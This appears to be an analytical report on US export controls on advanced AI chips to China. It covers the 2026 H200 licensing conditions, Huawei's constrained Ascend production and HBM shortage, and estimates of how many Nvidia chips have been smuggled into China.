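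The likely candidate was the B30A, which had one processor die and four memory stacks, compared with two dies and eight stacks in the flagship B300. Reports suggested it would have half the B300's performance at about half the price. The Institute for Progress estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, because a buyer could install twice as many chips. Halving a chip lowers its TPP but not its density, which is why the 2023 rule used both measures.

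Supporters of such sales argued that American chips would take customers from Huawei and slow China's own chip industry. The Institute for Progress replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand, and that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese suppliers whatever the US did. If that is right, the sales would add to China's compute without weakening its chipmakers much. This argument depends on how long Huawei's production falls short of demand.

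On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the US would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, and AMD's comparable MI325X in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 has the H100's computing power with faster memory, so its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. The reasons had also changed. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying that the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in its press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

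### The January 2026 conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now judge each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies. The B30A would not, since the Institute for Progress expected its TPP to be almost double the H100's. The exporter must also show or certify that:

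- the chip was already on sale in the US when BIS published the rule, and exports will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them;
- China's total purchases of the chip, measured by TPP, will not exceed 50% of what American customers have received for use in the US;
- no military or weapons user will receive the chips or gain remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its own customers and has physical security, and the application names any intended remote users in China, Russia and six other countries;
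- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment in the US.

Only exports from the US qualify, so the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, has to pass through the US on its way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the US raised tariffs in parallel on chips at the same performance levels, which is probably how the government meant to collect its 25%. China may not have wanted the chips. Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said Beijing was "rejecting" them.

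Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the change could narrow the performance gap between the chips the US restricts and those it allows from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The estimate assumes the H200 is freely available, which the conditions are meant to prevent.

### What a numerical limit does well and badly

A numerical limit is easy to apply. An exporter can look up a chip's speed, multiply it by the bit length and know within minutes whether it needs a licence. It does not have to judge whether a Chinese customer has military ties, as computer sellers did in the 1990s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also change the limit quickly. When companies complained that the 2022 rule had come without warning, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Firms further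 along the supply chain found the rules harder to apply. One told BIS that tens of millions of components, programs and other items needed checking, and another said that only a small group of experts could understand the rule. BIS disagreed, but simplified the calculation.

The weakness of a numerical limit is that chip designers can build products that stay within it. Nvidia exploited the link limit for at most thirteen months, from late October 2022 until November 2023, and the H800, announced in March 2023, was available for about eight of those months. The gap that the H20 used was open for seventeen months, until April 2025. BIS closed the first gap with a better formula, but it closed the second by singling out the H20, which its formula allowed. Each time, officials needed more than a year to respond to a product that Nvidia could develop in months.

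Epoch AI estimates that China legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 restriction, equal to about 220,000 H100e. Since an H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, that is roughly 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each. The estimate excludes the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold earlier.

If one ignores memory, the 2023 rule still more than tripled the price of legal compute for training in those sales. Chinese buyers paid about $82,000 for H20s with the combined computing power of one H100, which cost about $25,000 according to other figures in Epoch AI's study. Measured by memory bandwidth, the H20s sold together matched more than 1.7 million H100s. H100e counts only computing speed, so it makes these sales look much smaller than they were for companies that wanted to run models.

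A fixed limit also becomes stricter over time, because the best chips keep improving. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's top data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chips would have become nearly three times as fast between November 2023 and January 2026, and a chip that just met the limit at the start of that period would have fallen behind by that further factor. In the 1990s officials dealt with similar progress by repeatedly raising the MTOPS limit. Kessler gave a similar reason for allowing the H200, saying that export controls should "evolve with changes in technology".

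The January 2026 rule caps a chip's shipments to China at half its American shipments, so another chip redesigned only for China, as the H20 was, could not qualify. The cap is still loose, because it counts all American shipments since the chip's launch. If American customers had already received a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send 500,000 to China at once. Those would supply more than twice the computing power of all the H20s in Epoch AI's estimate.

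A laboratory can test a chip's speed, and sales records can help officials check compliance with the cap. Officials will find it much harder to confirm that an order for China took no factory capacity from an American customer, or that a Chinese cloud company has kept military users off its machines. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, which is few enough to review, but it has to rely on the exporter and the buyer for much of its information about what happens after delivery.

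## Have the controls held back chip production in China?

Keeping Nvidia's chips out of China matters less if Chinese companies can make good substitutes. The US and its allies have therefore also restricted what a maker of AI chips needs: lithography machines and other factory tools, the services of foreign foundries and, since the end of 2024, high-bandwidth memory. Most of the evidence about these restrictions concerns Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and the foundry SMIC, which makes chips for it.

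### Machines, foundries and memory

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese buyer, SMIC, at the last minute (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML has still not shipped one to China.

The US put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could keep making chips that Huawei designed, because a Taiwanese foundry's products mostly fell outside US law. In May 2020 BIS closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule. Foundries that used American tools or software, as every advanced foundry did, now needed a US licence to make chips to Huawei's designs. In August BIS extended the rule to chips for Huawei that other companies had designed. Huawei had already stockpiled several years' worth of American chips, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper by Gregory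 Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen still counts smartphone chip design among the fields in which early US controls reversed Chinese progress.

SMIC was the obvious replacement for TSMC, and in December 2020 the US put it on the Entity List too. The listing barred only equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below. (These figures are labels for manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean denser chips.) Many tools are used for both older and newer generations, so SMIC could keep buying them.

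The October 2022 rules went much further. They restricted advanced chipmaking tools for the whole of China and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories. According to Allen, foreign toolmakers had helped by planning factories, solving production problems and sometimes doing contract research on advanced processes. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own limits in 2023, which kept their toolmakers from taking over the American firms' customers. On 2 December 2024, BIS added HBM to the restricted goods and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply.

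Chinese firms anticipated most of these rules and bought equipment before they took effect. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 deep ultraviolet lithography machines (DUV, the generation before EUV), more than double the number at the end of 2023. Delays by US allies also helped Chinese firms. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls six months late or never. ASML could still sell China a DUV model capable of making 7-nanometre chips, and some of those machines went to SMIC. American toolmakers increasingly supplied China from factories outside the US.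 Their sales in China were 1.6 times the value of US exports of such equipment to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024.

A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop most remaining DUV sales and forbid ASML to service machines it has already sold. The ban on servicing could matter more. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance their yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

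### Making advanced chips without EUV

A lithography machine projects a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer with light, and a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the most advanced DUV machines use 193. DUV machines cannot print the finest layers of a modern chip in one exposure. Engineers therefore split a layer into several coarser patterns and print them one after another, a method called multipatterning. Each extra pass takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, so it adds cost and another chance of a defect.

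The Hindustan Times article reports that industry insiders estimate the yield (the share of usable chips on a wafer) at about 40% with this method, compared with the usual 80%. Halving the yield doubles the cost of each usable chip, and the extra passes raise it further by making each wafer more expensive.

Low yield hurts AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are large. If defects fall at random with the same density everywhere, then:

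share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area of the die in mm²)

Yield falls as dies, the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, get larger. In an example from Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei, a process that yields 70% working dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip yields only 12% for an 800-square-millimetre die. The formula behind that example gives 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the newer Ascend 950. By shrinking the dies, Huawei could get about twice as much usable silicon from each wafer.

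The smaller dies made the 950 slower than its predecessor. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire noted this drop in Huawei's published plans and took it as a sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. That is consistent with Epoch AI's explanation that Huawei accepted a slower chip to raise yield.

SMIC has nevertheless advanced further without EUV than the controls' designers would have wanted. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20%. An analyst at the broker Bernstein says in the Hindustan Times article that "they are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools.

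### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei does not publish the figure, so Epoch AI worked out how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips it could complete with that memory.

| Source of memory | Chip | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese memory other than HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
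| Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

Epoch AI converted these chips to 880,000 H100e, comparing 16-bit instead of 8-bit speeds for the 910C. For Nvidia, it estimated 5.9 million chips and 23 million H100e. Huawei's output, measured in computing power, is about 3.8% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip has six to seven times the computing power.

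The smuggling figures are the least certain in the table. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls the result speculative. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. If those 240,000 chips are never made, Huawei's total falls by about 120,000 H100e, to 3.3% of Nvidia's.

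The type of memory in the 950PR is also unclear. Huawei calls it HBM of its own design but does not name the manufacturer. Epoch AI concludes from the memory's low bandwidth and a purported photograph of the chip that it is probably closer to the cheaper memory used in phones.

Some outside evidence supports Epoch AI's total. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. The market researcher IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Huawei would have to ship over 900,000 more in the second half to reach that total, which is possible since its output is growing, but by no means certain.

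### Why memory is the bottleneck

SMIC could make far more Ascend dies than Huawei can use. Patel and colleagues estimated that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of dies, and that SMIC would have capacity for at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. But the dies are of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the three firms that dominate the HBM market are not allowed to sell it to China.

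Huawei relied largely on existing stockpiles in 2025. Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the HBM controls, according to Patel and colleagues, and Chinese firms obtained about 13 million stacks in all. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

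HBM is hard to make because manufacturers have to stack eight or more thin memory dies and join them with thousands of vertical connections, and a fault in one layer can ruin the stack. In October 2026 CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was preparing to start limited production of an advanced type, HBM3E, although only 20% to 30% of its output was usable. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, which relied on two unnamed sources, put the yield at SK Hynix, the Korean market leader, at around 70%. A company has little reason to start production at yields as low as CXMT's unless its customers badly need the memory. Reuters also reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. Beijing's requests in trade talks also suggest that HBM is scarce in China. In 2025 it asked Washington to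 relax the limits on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC.

Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, so its total output of computing power is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 Chinese memory makers should have narrowed the HBM gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's newer chips will have 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which still leaves Nvidia with about 100 times Huawei's output. Huawei does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth, which matters most for running models, with 1.4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

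Smuggling HBM would help Huawei, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei received ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's. Even if China increased its HBM capacity eighteenfold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make roughly 12 to 18 million H100e that year, less than Nvidia makes now.

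Forecasts that far ahead depend on Huawei's published schedule, which has already changed. In September 2026, Huawei said its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). An earlier launch would narrow the gap in chip speed but would not increase the supply of memory.

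### Comparing the estimates

Analysts have disagreed widely about the number of chips Huawei makes and much less about how it compares with Nvidia.

| Estimate | Published | Huawei chips, 2025 | Huawei chips, 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only | Not estimated |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
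| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | 4–5% |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

McGuire meant his high case to be an exaggeration, setting it at double the top of the range he took from public estimates. For 2025, however, it matches what SemiAnalysis had published three months earlier and what Epoch AI found later. His conclusion holds despite the error because Nvidia's output is so large that doubling Huawei's adds only two or three percentage points.

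SemiAnalysis was nearly right about 2025 but seems to have been too pessimistic about 2026. It expected Huawei's production to fall if no more foreign HBM got in. Instead, Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei intends the chip for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's text, because this stage needs a lot of calculation but comparatively little memory traffic. The HBM controls therefore affected the design of Huawei's chips as well as the number it made.

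Patel and colleagues also estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's figures imply about 0.8 H100e per 910C, so that would have been roughly 4 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output. If both studies are right, the HBM shortage has cut the compute Huawei could have produced by more than three-quarters. The estimate assumes that SMIC would have put all its available advanced capacity into the Ascend, so it is an upper limit. McGuire and SemiAnalysis both argue for keeping or tightening the controls, but the physical shortage and the price rises support their claims here.

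The effect of the lithography controls is harder to isolate. Samsung has EUV machines and still trails TSMC, so SMIC would probably have trailed TSMC even with them. But because of the controls, every advance SMIC makes requires extra lithography passes and results in more discarded chips.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

TSMC made millions of Huawei's Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, years after the US had forbidden it to do so without a licence. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million, while CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* gives 2 million. The orders came through another Chinese company, Sophgo, and were worth about $500 million, according to Epoch AI. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

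The scheme came to light in October 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TechInsights told TSMC, which stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. By then, most of the dies could no longer be recovered. If Huawei had enough memory and used 2.9 million dies in 910Cs, which take two each, it could make about 1.45 million chips with a total compute of up to 1.1 million H100e. That maximum is more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 and about five times the compute in all the H20s that China legally imported.

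The failure also makes Chinese chip production look larger than it was, because counts that credited the Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 to SMIC included some made by TSMC. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs, though Patel and colleagues estimate that it made a substantial number.

The prohibition had depended on a foundry knowing who its customer was. BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, which also sets criteria for the chip itself. A foundry must now presume that any processor it makes at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. It can set the presumption aside if the designer has approved or authorised status, or if the foundry or an approved packaging firm confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). This makes the controls harder to evade, because a shell company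 can disguise its owner much more easily than the size of its chip.

The rule is less effective at catching the smaller chips that Huawei also needs. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies. This would free capacity at SMIC for AI chips.

### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

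Many critics accept that the controls hurt Huawei and SMIC in the short run but think they will backfire. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, argues that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked despite decades of industrial policy. Beijing had long pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and tools, but they resisted because the foreign ones were better. After 2022, they had to consider that they might suddenly lose their foreign suppliers.

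There is good evidence that fear of this kind changes behaviour. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories, although no significant US control applied to it yet. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time.

Market share has also shifted in the direction the critics describe. Chinese toolmakers had 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, and their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. Bernstein's figures, reported in the Hindustan Times article, show a smaller rise, from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

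Huawei looked close to ruin after 2019, but by 2024 it was again selling phones with advanced Chinese-made processors. The components identified in one of its phone series that year included 33 from China and only 5 from elsewhere. CXMT has become the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary computer memory, and earned a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. SMIC's quarterly revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, and Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, reports that industry observers believe the shift to domestic chips has become irreversible whatever Washington does. A Shenzhen laboratory has reportedly built an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML equipment.

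Allen answers that China was already trying to do all this before the controls. A 2006 national plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In 2014 Beijing began a funding drive that has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the industry. A September 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese toolmakers, including their own EUV machines before 2030. The US began its modern series of chip controls only in April 2018, when it cut off the telecommunications company ZTE. A usable Chinese EUV machine in 2030 would therefore be close to the schedule Beijing set before the controls.

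According to CSIS data, research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after 2018, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Selling freely to China does not reliably keep it dependent on foreign suppliers. Allen points out that China came to dominate solar cells, including the equipment for making them, although the US never restricted that equipment.

Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies want independence more. He argues that this did not necessarily make them independent sooner, because the rules since 2022 have also taken away foreign parts and expertise that Chinese toolmakers relied on. His evidence runs only to late 2024, before Chinese toolmakers' market share jumped to 35%. Given that jump, the controls very likely helped Chinese toolmakers' sales at least somewhat.

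Those toolmakers mostly sell equipment for mature chips, the older and simpler kinds used in cars, appliances and power supplies. Shivakumar and his co-authors acknowledge that the gains probably reflect such sales. One of their examples is the toolmaker Naura, which supplies 60% of certain furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre process, several generations behind the one used for the Ascend. They compare the 35% share with a government target of 30%. But in the 2015 roadmap, as Allen quotes it, that target applied to equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips, so a 35% share of all tools does not show that China has met it.

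CXMT's profits likewise come from ordinary memory, which is in short supply worldwide, and SMIC attributed its record quarter to power, memory and controller chips. SMIC still prints Ascend chips with ASML's machines.

The controls seem to have helped China's production of mature chips and held back its production of advanced ones. They gave Chinese buyers a reason to try local tools for mature chips, where those tools were nearly good enough, but for advanced chips there was no local substitute for EUV or Korean HBM. Profits from mature chips may eventually pay for progress on advanced ones. CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, and Tom's Hardware reports that it should be ready around the end of 2026. The plant will cost at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion), and CXMT's third-quarter profit alone would cover that three times.

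## How many controlled chips have been smuggled into China?

Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand for AI chips, and US law bars Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so brokers smuggle them in. Nobody records the size of this trade. In the most detailed estimate, published in April 2026, Epoch AI put the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (median; 90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is three times the computing power of all the H20s that China had legally imported. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which is generally legal.

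### What the allegations add up to

Epoch AI started from a database of twelve cases that prosecutors or journalists had made public, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and left out attempts known to have failed. The cases range from a college student with six chips to companies accused of moving tens of thousands. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 H100e, almost nine-tenths of the total.

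Courts have confirmed very little of this total. One conviction involved Alan Hao Hsu, who lived near Houston, and his company, Hao Global. Prosecutors accused Hsu of sending $160 million worth of H100s and H200s towards China and Hong Kong under false shipping papers between October 2024 and May 2025, and he pleaded guilty in the case. The US attorney called it the first conviction for diverting AI chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). He also said that investigators had kept about $100 million worth from leaving the country, so the value in a smuggling headline can be much larger than the value of what arrived. From the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, which is 0.6% of the alleged total.

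### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed charges against three people connected to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds AI servers. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as the final user, while brokers sent the machines on to China. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. The company said that the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it was cooperating (Scannell 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*).

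The $2.5 billion figure is the value of the servers the intermediary bought. The indictment's most specific claim about deliveries to China is that at least $510 million worth of servers went there in about three weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, so Epoch AI assumed a total between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

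Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish the full amount or anyone else's guilt. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Liaw's trial was due to begin in November 2026, but Patel (2026) reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that it had been postponed to March 2027.

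### Megaspeed

The evidence is weaker against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese games business. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI quotes reports that these imports contained at least 136,000 chips, but that Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI entered the difference of 50,000 chips in its database.

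Those chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI's model therefore allows for any number from zero to 50,000 having reached China.

In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments released a joint statement with a chronology of the Megaspeed investigation, which Business Today summarised. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the joint statement announced no charges.

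On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, by Eastland and Diaz, quotes the BIS filing as citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS can list a company on that basis without showing that it has smuggled anything. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls. Eastland and Diaz report that one of the other firms was a unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denied ever having diverted restricted chips.

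### From allegations to an estimate

To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI had to guess how much of what people allege is true and how much smuggling nobody has noticed. In simplified form:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumed that about 80% of the reporting is accurate, on top of the separate allowances for Supermicro and Megaspeed. If one takes the midpoint for each of those two cases (three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of the missing Megaspeed chips), the 282,000 H100e shrink to about 150,000. The answer then depends on the detection rate, for which Epoch AI used a median of about 25% and a 90% interval from 10% to 80%. (A note in the same study puts the upper end at 60%.)

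| Alleged compute counted as real | 10% detected | 25% detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (282,000 H100e) | 2.8 million | 1.1 million | 350,000 |
| With the discounts (150,000) | 1.5 million | 600,000 | 190,000 |
| With the discounts, without Megaspeed (110,000) | 1.1 million | 440,000 | 140,000 |

Lowering the detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimate by eight, while leaving out Megaspeed reduces it by only about a quarter. Epoch AI's full model, which repeatedly draws random values for every input, gives a median of 530,000 H100e, close to the middle row, and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, which seems inconsistent with the lower end of that interval.

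No one has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips, so Epoch AI drew on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that the rate should be higher than for drugs, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace earlier shipments. The rate could be higher still, because the formula uses the share of compute detected, not the share of cases, and a scheme worth billions involves many more employees, auditors and shipping records than a merchant with sixty chips. At a 25% detection rate, smugglers would have moved another 450,000 H100e that nobody had noticed by April 2026, about four times as much as in the Supermicro scheme.

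Large new allegations have appeared since then. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged the owner of the supplier Earthmade Computer with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers. The technology news site The Information alleged that a network of Chinese and Singaporean companies, which it linked to Megaspeed, had moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips into China. If so, this network alone smuggled nearly as much as Epoch AI's whole database contains. But Reuters could not verify the allegation, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Some of the chips may also already be in the database under Megaspeed.

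### Counting the sellers

Smugglers also have to find buyers in China, where selling the chips is legal, so some advertise. This allowed Epoch AI to estimate the total a second way, by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. In the summer of 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips.

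Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025. It assumed each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, a wide range because some sellers mentioned dozens of chips a month and others mentioned orders for thousands. If 75 sellers each sold about 1,600 chips, roughly the midpoints of the 2024 seller range and the sales range on a logarithmic scale, they would sell 120,000 chips a year in total. Epoch AI scaled its result up because some companies probably import chips themselves without a dealer. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US restricted the H20 and, according to the Financial Times, smugglers brought in over $1 billion worth of chips.

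The estimate from the sellers' side had a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the one built from indictments, which had the lower estimate. The combined median is still as high as 660,000 because both models allow for a few extremely high values, which pull averages up. Averaging also narrowed the interval, which would be fully justified only if the two models could not err in the same direction for the same reason, but they share some newspaper reporting.

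The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had made a similar estimate for 2024 alone. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS researchers also found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which together implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

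Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000 chips. This is close to CNAS's estimate, but the two aren't independent because Epoch AI took its range of seller numbers and most of its sales volumes from CNAS. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated 280,000 chips with three times the total computing power of those smuggled in 2024. Computing power rose faster than the number of chips because about half of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

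Prices give a rough idea of what the controls achieved even where they failed to keep the chips out. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and one order in its database, for about 2,000 chips, rose from about $50 million to $103 million. A buyer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same budget, though the mark-up also makes smuggling profitable. *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* (Jacobs) reports Nvidia's argument that smuggled servers are also a poor long-term investment because they get no official support or software updates. Chinese customers evidently still think they are worth the money.

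### The gap in the Malaysian trade figures

Customs data provide evidence independent of press reports and prosecutions, but the records that name restricted chips show only a small flow. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted processors, worth a total of $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. C4ADS warns that these counts almost certainly understate the flow because it could count only chips named in the documents.

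Comparing two countries' records of the same trade avoids part of that problem. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. If the servers missing from Malaysia's records cost as much per unit of compute as those in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

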